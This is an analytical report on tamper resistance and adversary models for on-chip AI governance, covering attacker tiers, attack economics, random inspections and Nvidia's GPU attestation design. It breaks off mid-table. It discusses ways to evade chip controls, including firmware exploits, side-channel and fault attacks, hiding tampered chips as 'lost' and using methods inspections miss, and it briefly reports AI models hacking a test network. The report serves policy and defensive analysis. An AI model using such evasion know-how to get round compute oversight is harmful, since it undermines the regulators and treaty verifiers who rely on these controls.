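# Tamper resistance and adversary models for on-chip AI governance

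## Background: AI chips that must resist their owners

On-chip governance uses functions in or attached to AI chips to report, prove or limit how people use those chips. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train the most capable models, and only a few companies can make them, so people who want to regulate AI have become interested in the hardware. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the concept under this name in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Other writers call the same functions hardware-enabled mechanisms.

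One proposed use is to prove a chip's location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge is sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area, and a government could learn whether exported chips have been moved to a country under export controls.

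The second use is proving what a chip computed. For example, a meter on the chip could count clock cycles and the chip could sign the count, letting a developer show a regulator that a training run stayed under a legal threshold without handing over the model. The third use is stopping or slowing a chip that has no valid licence, meaning a signed, limited authorisation to keep working at full performance. O'Gara and colleagues proposed all three for AI chips, although several of the parts needed already ship in products.

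### From die to rack

An accelerator starts as a die, the piece of silicon that carries the arithmetic circuits. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) base a cooling estimate on a die of 820 square millimetres, about 29 millimetres on a side, that gives off 700 watts. The manufacturer places the die and stacks of memory side by side in a package, on a thin connecting layer called the interposer. The memory holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while the die works on them. The package sits on a circuit board with power circuitry and some permanent storage for firmware, the low-level code that runs on a device's control processors.

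A typical server holds eight of these accelerators. The cloud company Vultr's *hardware overview* describes Nvidia's HGX B200 layout, in which switch chips called NVSwitch connect the eight GPUs and let any two of them exchange 1.8 terabytes a second. The server also has ordinary processors (CPUs) and 14 network adapters that carry traffic to other machines. At the largest scale, the product is a whole rack, such as the GB200 NVL72. Nvidia's software inventory for that rack lists separate firmware for the computing trays, the switch trays and the power shelf.

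Nearly all of these parts contain firmware. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists firmware on the GPU tray for the GPUs (their start-up code), the NVSwitch chips, a management controller, a reprogrammable logic chip and a separate security chip, the external root of trust. The release notes for an earlier version, Nvidia's *Version 25.02.5*, also cover the network adapters and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small independent computer that administrators use to run the server remotely. The BMC has its own network interface, and according to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, administrators can install firmware through it.

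A governance function could go at almost any of these levels, but each level lacks some information about the system. A host CPU can list the devices in its own server but may have no information about the rest of the cluster, and a network adapter has information only about its direct neighbours. Owners can also recombine working parts. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres.

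### The owner as attacker

Most chip security protects a device's owner from other people. The security chip in an iPhone, for example, keeps a thief from getting the owner's fingerprint data and encryption keys.

Confidential computing comes closer to what on-chip governance needs, because it shuts out the party that owns the hardware. It is already deployed in Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs, where it encrypts data moving between CPU and GPU so that a cloud company can rent out a machine without seeing what the customer does on it. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) calls the result "tamper-proof". That may be fair if the cloud company attacks through software, but the company could also open the case. Hopper's mode is a kind of protected computing area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*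 (2024) says that current TEEs are not secure against physical attack and that their security model assumes whoever has physical access will not attack.

On-chip governance cannot rely on trusting the chip's owner, because the company that bought the chip may want to falsify its location report or disable its licence check. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a different kind of threat model, "in which the users themselves could be attackers".

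The owner also has time. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how banks protected the modules that hold their customers' PINs. The maintenance engineer was the hardest person to keep out, because a dishonest one could switch off the sensors during one visit and come back later for the keys. An accelerator's owner can work on the chip without waiting for a visit, and O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years. A rich owner can also buy extra chips and destroy them while learning how they work. Similar contests have taken place in other industries. Pay-TV companies spent years fighting pirates who cloned subscriber cards, and printer makers fought independent cartridge makers, who were entering the market lawfully.

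A successful attack is more serious if it can be repeated cheaply on other chips. If finding the attack costs F and applying it costs c per chip, then attacking n chips costs F + nc in total, or F/n + c each. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, an F of several million dollars adds only tens of dollars per chip, so protection depends mainly on c. Chris Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who responded to the early proposals, noted that a memory flaw in firmware common to every chip would make the attack very cheap, whereas an attack that needs custom hardware to extract a unique key from each chip could cost far more. Rohlf added that repairs would be harder than for ordinary software, because the adversary holds the faulty device. O'Gara and colleagues think short product cycles help somewhat, because attackers have to start again if each new generation fixes the flaws in the last one, but this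 doesn't protect chips already sold.

### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

The defences rest on standard cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the common SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone may have the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them.

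To prepare a firmware update, the chip maker's engineers write the new code, m, which includes a version number. They compute its hash, H(m), and use the maker's private key to produce a signature, s = Sign(private key, H(m)). The code and signature then travel together to the chip, over the internet or on a memory stick. The route does not need to be secure, because the signature protects the update against alteration. Petrie and colleagues rely on this property when they propose regular updates for chips with no internet connection.

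The chip receives a file, m′, which may differ from the one the maker sent. It computes H(m′) and runs Verify(public key, H(m′), s), using a copy of the maker's public key that the factory placed in memory nobody can rewrite. If an attacker changed even one bit on the way, the check fails and the chip rejects the file. If the check succeeds, the chip may also compare the file's version number with one it has stored and reject anything older. Engineers call this rollback protection, and it matters because old firmware also has a valid signature but still contains any flaws the maker has since fixed.

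Signature checks depend on the public key stored in the chip, the circuit that does the checking and the first code that runs. Together these form the root of trust, the small part of a chip on which all its other security checks depend. An owner who replaces the stored key can sign any code and have the chip accept it. A thief who steals the maker's private key can do the same without touching the chip. A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that the code is free of mistakes.

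Secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts. The root of trust verifies the first piece of firmware and runs it, and the process continues from one processor to the next. On recent Nvidia GPUs, the chain goes from the external root of trust, where the board has one, through three internal processors that Nvidia labels FSP, GSP and SEC2. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reconstructs this sequence from driver code and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer. Outsiders cannot inspect the exact hand-off between GSP and SEC2 because it happens inside the hardware.

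In attestation, the signed message goes in the other direction, from the chip to a verifier. The chip has its own key pair, and a registry holds the public key. Ideally, the chip generates the pair itself so that the private key never exists anywhere else. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it together with hashes of the firmware it is running, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key from the registry. The random number prevents the owner from replaying a response the chip signed before the owner changed its firmware. Hopper GPUs already attest their identity and firmware this way.

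Attestation fails if the private key leaks. In the location scheme, an owner who reads the key out of one chip can load it onto another, leave that second chip in a permitted country to answer the challenges, and use the first one anywhere. Even if the key stays secret, the chip will put a valid signature on a false count if someone has tampered with the meter.

### Resistant, evident, responsive

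Keeping the owner's hands off the keys and meters is a physical problem, and three terms for physical protection are easy to mix up.

"Tamper-resistant" means hard to open or alter. The chip on a bank card, for example, is expensive to copy even for a thief who has the card for weeks. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if some relevant attackers have the budget to defeat it and others don't. They reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that would defeat every relevant attacker. That is a much stronger claim, and the governance literature uses the word more often than it provides evidence for it.

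Tamper-evident means that interference leaves signs an inspection can find. The foil seal under the lid of a medicine bottle doesn't keep anyone out, but a buyer can see if it has been broken. Anderson describes "tattle-tale containers" that did the same job for paper cipher keys in transit. Petrie and colleagues think tamper-evident enclosures for accelerators could be quicker and simpler to build than the alternatives, but useful only where inspectors can reach the chips and misuse doesn't have to be stopped immediately.

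A tamper-responsive device detects interference and reacts to it. Early bank security modules ran the power supply for their key memory through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. Such devices usually need constant power, and harmless conditions, such as cold during shipping, can trigger them. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

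### How the open problems came to be listed

The current discussion began with two reports published ten days apart in January 2024, both written with US export controls on AI chips in mind. One, from CNAS, was fairly optimistic. It found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, and that moderate effort could probably fill the gaps. The unsolved problem was security against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, especially tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing. CNAS estimated that this would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. It suggested starting with firmware updates that add an early form of operating licence to exported chips, then moving to tamper-evident chips with occasional inspections. Governments would also need a way to track who owns the chips, because no chip feature does this.

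The other report was *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at the research institute RAND. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, covers two mechanisms, along with attacks that might compromise them and possible protections. O'Gara and colleagues credit the RAND team with a licensing scheme and with the "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. According to O'Gara and colleagues, licensing still needs research into how an owner might get around the function that slows an unlicensed chip, and the fixed set needs a secure way to replace broken chips, since chips in large clusters fail regularly.

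In August 2024, a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, raised the standard for tamper resistance. It proposed a system for proving or enforcing updateable rules on AI chips. Because the system was designed with international agreements in mind, the attacker might be a government. The memo required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. It rated the necessary parts between 2 and 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where 2 is little more than a formulated concept. It left the security of the assembly chain out of scope.

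The interim report by Petrie and colleagues, dated 23 August, called for a fully open-source design and turned the plan into eleven research questions, including how to cool a sealed accelerator, how to disable it permanently after a break-in, how to recover from a faulty update or a stolen signing key, and how to convince all sides that nobody has hidden a backdoor in the design. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was technically feasible. They did not know whether a state could already break the best existing enclosures, or how much it would cost to break each additional device, and that uncertainty bears directly on the memo's first requirement.

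O'Gara and colleagues drew their longer list from a workshop held the same month with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. These documents share several contributors. Kulp worked on the RAND report and the 2025 paper, Petrie on the interim report and the 2025 paper, and Onni Aarne on the CNAS report and the interim report, so the documents' agreement about what is missing is weaker evidence than it looks. Hardware-security academics from several universities also contributed to the 2025 paper, and they added further concerns. Existing secure components, including trusted execution environments and protected memory, were designed with other attackers in mind, and nobody had established how well they would resist this one. It was also unclear whether today's secure boot is good enough for licensing. Much anti-tamper research concerns smart cards and other low-power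 chips, whereas an accelerator draws hundreds of watts. Even a small rate of false alarms could disrupt training across thousands of accelerators. Testing the known protections on real accelerators may be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers start with reprogrammable chips as stand-ins.

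## Who the attackers are and how much security is enough

Engineers can only judge whether a protection is adequate by considering a particular attacker. A sealed case might stop a company that wants to avoid a reporting rule but barely delay a government laboratory. The right level of security also depends on what the attacker wants, how many chips it needs to break and whether it minds getting caught.

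### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari (2026) objects in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that writers on AI governance often treat "tamper-proof" as a property a chip either has or lacks. Ansari instead sorts attackers into three tiers, mainly by their resources.

Commercial companies are the weakest attackers. They own or rent accelerators and want to save on licence fees or avoid reporting requirements. Ansari expects them to attack the logic rather than the silicon, for example by modifying firmware where secure boot is weak, restructuring a workload so that monitoring software misclassifies it, or exploiting a mistake in the code that checks licences. These attacks mostly require good programmers. A company also has to keep its attack secret, because it has a lawful business to lose. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle counter these attacks, and high-end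 accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 already have both in some form.

The next type of attacker is a well-resourced non-state group in a country that leaves it alone, such as a smuggling ring that resells export-controlled chips. Such a group has physical possession of the chip and can hire hardware specialists, and secrecy matters less to it because no inspector is likely to visit. Ansari thinks physical attacks become realistic at this level, though on selected chips rather than on an industrial scale. The group can buy commercial equipment for side-channel attacks, which recover a key from a chip's power use or emissions, and for fault injection, which could make a licence check return the wrong result. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of tiny security blocks in each chip. Ansari thinks the planned 40,000 or so transistors per block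 would leave little room for defences against these attacks.

States are the strongest attackers. They have semiconductor failure analysis laboratories, the kind chip makers use to find defects, where specialists can open a chip's package, probe the wires inside or edit the circuit with a focused ion beam. Ansari's typical state attacker is a treaty member that wants to escape the treaty's limits without leaving evidence. Ansari thinks even a very capable state could not afford to probe or edit thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a state that plants a backdoor in a whole production run. This argument depends on the cost per chip of the laboratory attacks, which Ansari doesn't give.

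### Four uses, different opponents

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe four uses for flexHEG, the system proposed in the August 2024 memo, and ask who would attack it in each.

| Use | Attacker and access | Staff and tools | Need for secrecy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI developer, in its own data centre or remotely through a cloud provider | A small number of trusted employees; firmware flaws, found or bought; tampering with a few chips | High | Get round national rules |
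| Treaty verification | A state that owns the accelerators and may have helped to design flexHEG | Possibly hundreds of specialists with advanced tools | High | Break the treaty while appearing to comply |
| Treaty enforcement | A state that owns the accelerators | Possibly thousands of experts; methods they can repeat across a fleet | High at first, none once the state breaks the treaty openly | Keep using the chips without limits |
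| Protecting AI systems | Outsiders, or a rogue employee inside the data centre | Perhaps one insider; any method that opens one machine | Usually high until the theft is over | Steal model weights or designs |

In the domestic case, the developer's main difficulty is that any of its own staff might report the scheme. A firmware flaw suits the developer because, if someone notices it, the company can say it didn't know. Petrie and Aarne expect only a handful of employees to take part, but their own example suggests that a conspiracy can grow larger. Dozens of Volkswagen employees worked on the modifications that let its cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

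Several of the listed attacks don't require anyone to open a chip, so even a perfect enclosure wouldn't prevent them. An owner could secretly connect two clusters it had declared as separate, or exploit a badly written rule so that a forbidden workload counts as a permitted one. Thieves could steal the keys that authorise the devices.

The two schemes overlap, but the one based on purpose is more useful for setting requirements. Ansari's top tier is a single category, whereas Petrie and Aarne place the same state in two scenarios that need different hardware. But their four uses leave out the smuggling ring from Ansari's middle tier, because it is neither a regulated developer nor a party to a treaty, and it already has the chips.

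### Covert and overt adversaries

A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt adversary doesn't care whether it is detected. CNAS used this distinction in 2024 to describe three contexts, which O'Gara and colleagues adopted. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery, and in an openly adversarial one, they spend very heavily and are indifferent to it. These categories pair larger budgets with less concern about discovery, but a small buyer of smuggled chips has little money and, if no inspector can reach it, no reason to hide.

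Petrie and Aarne conclude that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if a treaty only needs verification, because a state willing to break the treaty openly has no need to fool the verifier. Enforcement is harder because a promise about how a country will use its accelerators next year means little if the country can remove the guarantee hardware by then. The enclosure must therefore permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker gets past the checks or extracts the keys.

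A state can also switch from covert to overt attacks. Its laboratories could secretly spend years learning to defeat the enclosure on a few chips that it had reported as lost. Once they had a method, the state could leave the treaty and openly use the method on every chip it owned.

### One chip or a whole fleet

The number of chips an attacker must break depends on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne point out that one compromised device could be enough to steal valuable model weights, while an owner who wants to escape licensing might have to modify thousands or millions.

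The cost per chip hardly matters to a thief. If a model's weights were worth $1 billion to a rival, a $20 million attack on a single machine would return 50 times its cost, even if it ruined a hundred chips in the process. A secret shared by a whole product line would be just as tempting, since breaking one chip would defeat the protection on all of them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider it implausible in *Superintelligence Strategy* that model weights and research ideas could be protected from a superpower. They think the effort could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on. They would rather aim for defences that stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideological insiders. If they are right, a hardened accelerator closes only one of several routes by which a superpower could get the weights.

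An owner who wants computing power has to repeat the attack on many chips, which gives the defender more options. Petrie and Aarne's design goals reflect this. They want flexHEG to be secure against non-invasive attacks, because an attacker can scale those up, but only resistant to invasive ones.

### When breaking a fleet pays

Petrie and Aarne want the cost of getting round the system to exceed the benefit for most actors in most circumstances. They don't require absolute security.

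As before, F is the cost of finding a method and c the cost per chip. With probability y an attempt on a chip works, and the attacker gains V, the extra value of a chip without restrictions. Otherwise the attempt ruins the chip, and the attacker loses R. The expected profit from n chips is n(yV − c − (1−y)R) − F, so the attack breaks even at

n = F / (yV − c − (1−y)R)

As an example with invented numbers, let F be $20 million, c $5,000, y 0.8, V $30,000 and R $10,000. Each attempt then brings in $24,000 on average, less $5,000 for the work and $2,000 for ruined chips, which leaves $17,000. At that rate, the attacker needs about 1,180 chips to recover the $20 million. A start-up with 200 accelerators would lose money on the attack, while an owner with 100,000 would make about $1.7 billion.

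Raising F does little to deter the large owner. If the defender makes the method five times as expensive to find, so that F is $100 million, the break-even point rises to about 5,900 chips, but the owner of 100,000 still makes $1.6 billion. Raising c works much better. At $22,000 per chip, the denominator reaches zero, and no fleet is large enough for the attack to pay. Petrie's embedded off-switches are meant to raise c, since an attacker would have to deal with thousands of blocks on every chip.

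This lever doesn't work against a software-only method, which has no cost per chip. With c at zero and everything else unchanged, the break-even point falls to about 910 chips. Software is also unlikely to ruin chips, and a good exploit may work nearly every time, so a fairer comparison also sets y to 1 and R to zero, which gives about 670. The bigger change comes after someone has found the flaw. The owner can apply the method to a whole fleet in an afternoon, and if anyone publishes it, F is zero for everybody else and the attack pays from the first chip. A published hardware method would also spread, but each new user would still need the equipment and have to pay c.

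The model also helps with a disagreement about states. Ansari thinks chip-by-chip laboratory work is economically implausible at scale. Petrie and Aarne think a state might systematically disable flexHEG on many accelerators, depending on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost of each modification. Their caution seems better founded. A state that cannot legally buy advanced chips may value a freed one far above its market price, and if V is $300,000, c would have to reach $238,000 before the attack stopped paying. The time required may not prevent the attack either. If one machine could modify two chips a day (another invented figure), 14 machines would modify about 10,000 in a year. Real edits might be much slower or fail more often, and only tests on actual accelerators can settle that.

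### Cheaper searches for flaws

F is the number that AI is most likely to reduce. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which these two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in, but it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest run used about $50 of computing. No security team was watching that run, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

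A company network is a different target from an accelerator's firmware. The security company Irregular runs a test that is somewhat closer to a firmware attack because it uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39% success rate on the test's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

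If AI cut the cost of finding a firmware flaw from $20 million to $2 million, the break-even point for the software attack would fall from about 670 chips to 67. Companies in Ansari's lowest tier could then afford attacks that once required a much larger budget. AI may help chip makers at least as much on new products, because they have the source code and can run the same models on their firmware before selling a chip. It helps them less with chips already sold if the owners don't want to install the fix.

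AI reduces c less for a physical attack, since somebody still has to handle each chip. But O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that attackers now use machine learning to defeat established side-channel defences. At the same time, new chips have smaller features under more layers of metal, which makes the right circuit harder to find.

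### What random inspections catch

The break-even model leaves out punishment, which is what a covert adversary fears. Suppose inspectors pick m chips at random from a large fleet. A share f of the fleet has been through the attacker's workshop, and the inspectors' test notices tampering with probability p when it is there. Each inspected chip exposes the attacker with probability pf, so the chance that at least one does is

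1 − (1 − pf)^m

If the owner has tampered with 1% of the chips and the test detects every tampered chip it is used on, inspecting 300 chips gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the test detects only half of them, the chance falls to 78%, and inspectors need to check about 600 chips to reach 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 inspections are about as informative for 500,000 chips as for 50,000.

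These odds are bad for a company that wants to cheat on a large scale. With the invented prices above, an owner of 100,000 accelerators who secretly modified 2,000 would make $14 million. Even with the weaker test, 300 inspections would catch the owner 95% of the time, so a fine of $15 million would wipe out the expected profit. If the owner modified fewer than about 1,180 chips to lower the risk of being caught, it wouldn't recover the cost of finding the method.

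Inspections are much worse at catching small thefts and secret research. If the owner has opened ten of 100,000 chips, the same 300 inspections have about a 3% chance of finding any of them, even with a perfect test.

The formula also assumes that inspectors can choose from every chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could report modified chips as lost or otherwise unavailable. Hardware fails often enough to make this excuse plausible. They cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that officials verify that any chip an owner declares inoperable has been decommissioned, which would close part of this gap.

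The value of p also depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose p is 0.5 because the test catches one way of opening the enclosure and misses another. An attacker who knows this will use the method the test misses, so p becomes zero and no number of inspections will detect the tampering.

### Is tamper evidence the right standard?

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper-proofing. The hardware only has to make evasion cost more than compliance for companies and non-state groups, while an attack by a state has to leave traces that inspectors can find later. This approach is modeled on nuclear safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them.

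For covert adversaries this is a sensible standard. It replaces the very hard engineering problem of keeping a state out of its own chips with the easier one of making tampering detectable, and the inspection formula shows that even a mediocre test can deter large-scale cheating if inspectors check enough chips. But deterrence also requires real punishment, and the precedents are mixed. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations riskier through impromptu inspections. It is a poor example, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

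Ansari acknowledges several differences between chips and nuclear material. Radiation can reveal a nuclear shipment at a border, but a smuggled accelerator emits nothing unusual. The IAEA works with the consent of member states and cannot enforce anything by itself. Nuclear safeguards also took decades to build.

Tamper evidence does not stop an overt adversary. In December 2002, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon reactor and expelled the inspectors. The breach was obvious, but the country still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Other countries had years of warning because turning the material into a weapon takes time. A country that had secretly found a software flaw could remove the restrictions on its accelerators on the day it left a treaty, so the warning would be of little use.

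Tamper evidence also needs inspectors, who can't reach much of Ansari's middle tier. Ansari's other test, that evasion should cost more than compliance, doesn't work well for that tier either. A buyer under export controls may be unable to get a licence at any price, so it will compare the cost of the attack with the cost of smuggling other chips or renting them abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues use a more practical measure for this group, the expected number of smuggled chips that work. They think firmware features would reduce that number, although they don't expect perfect security.

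Against overt adversaries, the enclosure has to respond to a break-in by destroying the chip or its keys, but it doesn't have to succeed every time. If a failed attempt costs the attacker a $30,000 chip and the other invented prices stay the same, the attack is unprofitable once its success rate drops below about 58%. For the state that values a freed chip at $300,000, the rate would have to fall below 11%.

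## Firmware protection on today's accelerators

A licence check or usage meter in firmware is useless if the owner can install different firmware. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already make this hard, but Nvidia publishes only general descriptions of how they do it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the design. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, recorded what an H100 exchanged with its driver (the server software that controls the GPU) and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. A later version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, appeared at a machine learning conference in 2026.

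### From power-on to a signed report

At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret device identity key into fuses on each GPU die and issues a certificate for it. Every GPU has a different key, and nobody can rewrite it. According to the patents, only SEC2, a security processor on the die, can read it.

A processor called the FSP starts early in the GPU's boot sequence. Its boot ROM, code fixed in the silicon at the factory, checks Nvidia's signature on the FSP's firmware. On boards with an external root of trust, a Microchip controller also checks this firmware, so an attacker has to get past both checks.

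The FSP then helps start the GSP, which manages the GPU's memory and other resources. The GSP's firmware usually comes with the driver, which loads it into the server's ordinary memory. The owner controls that memory, so they could alter the firmware there. But the FSP runs the GSP's small first program only if it has a valid Nvidia signature, and that program checks the main one in the same way. Driver code suggests that on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, SEC2 can do the FSP's part.

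If confidential computing is on, the driver and the GSP next agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect different kinds of traffic. The GPU also hides most of its control registers, the addresses through which the server reads and changes its settings. The researchers tried to read all 4.2 million addresses on an H100. About 8% returned data with confidential computing off, but only 1,042 did with it on.

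The GPU can now attest. It mixes its fused secret with hashes of its firmware to produce an attestation key, and uses this key to sign a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier, which can run on the customer's side or as an online service at Nvidia, then works through several checks:

1. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the others.
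2. It asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It checks the signature on the report.
4. It downloads the expected hashes for that driver and firmware version from another Nvidia server and compares them with the report.

Secure boot would not be enough without these checks. Gu and colleagues point out that firmware can still carry a valid signature after Nvidia has revoked it.

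The weak point for a regulator is that every step depends on Nvidia. The company makes the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the expected hashes and runs the revocation service. An American agency might accept that dependence, but a rival government in a treaty probably wouldn't.

### What outsiders still cannot check

An Nvidia talk identifies the FSP as the processor that produces the attestation report, while the patents identify SEC2. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* treats this discrepancy as unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

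A more important gap is that nobody outside Nvidia knows what all 1,042 readable registers do, and the researchers want the company to explain why they need to stay readable. Another is that the software that launches computations on the GPU is closed-source, so the researchers could only guess how it protects those computations.

In the traffic the researchers could observe, Nvidia had encrypted the contents but not always the metadata. For example, the driver encrypts its commands to the GSP but leaves the queue's position markers readable and writable in shared memory. A hostile server might use them to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The team reported its findings to Nvidia. The leak is fairly small for a cloud customer, but a usage meter that relied on the same channel would need its own way to detect missing or repeated messages.

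### What Nvidia's threat model excludes

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks that confidential computing should withstand. These include software attacks, rollback to older software, replay of old messages, attacks on the cryptography, and "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device to read traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The list excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

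The sophisticated category includes opening the GPU's package to probe the wires between the die and its memory. Gu and colleagues explain that because the threat model treats this as highly impractical, the GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory while running and relies on access controls instead. The attack is difficult because the wiring is dense and an attempt may well destroy the chip. These obstacles will deter someone with one stolen GPU, but they offer less protection against a state laboratory that can afford to destroy a hundred GPUs.

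Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* is more cautious. It excludes all side-channel and physical attacks, without distinguishing basic from sophisticated ones. It also assumes that the operator will keep the service available, because the operator can always turn off the power, block the network or refuse to start the customer's workload.

### Why this doesn't bind the operator

Confidential computing works for a cloud customer because the customer can withhold its model. The customer encrypts the model and releases the decryption key only after the GPU passes attestation. If the cloud operator has tampered with the firmware, attestation fails and the model stays encrypted.

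An AI company that trains its own model on its own GPUs is both the customer and the operator. It already has the model, so nobody can punish a failed attestation by withholding the key. It also controls the server, so it can turn off confidential computing, which makes the GPU run slightly faster. Petrie and Aarne similarly point out that trusted execution environments in general make it harder to falsify a record of a workload but don't stop a developer from running different software with no record.

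Reporting constrains the operator only if a missing report has consequences. A regulator could keep a list of every chip and treat a missing report as a violation, or the firmware could slow the chip down until it receives a licence. The licence option could build on secure boot, which, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, always limits the GPU to authenticated firmware, whether or not a customer wants confidentiality. But the operator could still block messages from the regulator, so the chip would have to treat a missing licence as a refusal.

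Some of the customer's protections also hinder governance. Confidential computing disables the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is doing, but Petrie and Aarne list those counters as a possible way to measure training. Confidential computing also blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, which rules out some designs for an add-on monitor unless Nvidia changes the implementation.

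### From single GPUs to whole racks

Multi-GPU support is the biggest improvement since the 2024 reports. Confidential computing on Hopper at first covered only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, which was of little use for training large models. A confidential virtual machine is a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the rest of the server cannot read it. Nvidia later added a mode for eight Hopper GPUs and extended attestation to the four switches that connect them. To keep traffic between the GPUs fast, this mode leaves it unencrypted.

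Blackwell closes that gap by encrypting NVLink, the connection between GPUs, in hardware. In August 2025, Nvidia's release notes still limited the older multi-GPU mode to Hopper. By July 2026, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* listed support for up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink on the HGX B200 and B300 servers.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows a server with eight B200s by running the same workloads with it on and off, changing nothing else. A well-configured model lost about 1–3% of its speed when run with confidential computing on, but standard software settings could increase the loss to 30–40%. Training on all eight GPUs lost 10–13%, which the researchers attribute entirely to encrypting the data the GPUs exchange. Nvidia's own test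 on the B300, which covered only running a model, found throughput losses between 1% and 7.5%.

A governance function might avoid most of this overhead, which comes from encrypting traffic. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a single exchange at start-up. A regulator that only wanted to know which firmware a GPU was running could request the signed report and leave the traffic unencrypted, but a report from start-up would not show what firmware the GPU was running a month later.

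Nvidia's next generation extends the protection to an entire rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts traffic across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Vultr among the cloud companies adopting the technology.

Large training runs use many racks, and there is less evidence about protection at that scale. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. Within a server, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its container software, every GPU must be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU workload must put all the machine's GPUs in the same virtual machine. None of these improvements adds protection against someone who opens the chip's package.

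### Four ways to defeat firmware protection

The main weaknesses differ in how much access an attacker needs and how easily the attack spreads to other chips.

| Weakness | Access needed | Does it scale to a fleet? | Standard countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug in firmware | Control of the server, sometimes from a distance | Yes, at almost no cost per chip | Testing, safer programming languages and proofs; signed fixes with rollback protection |
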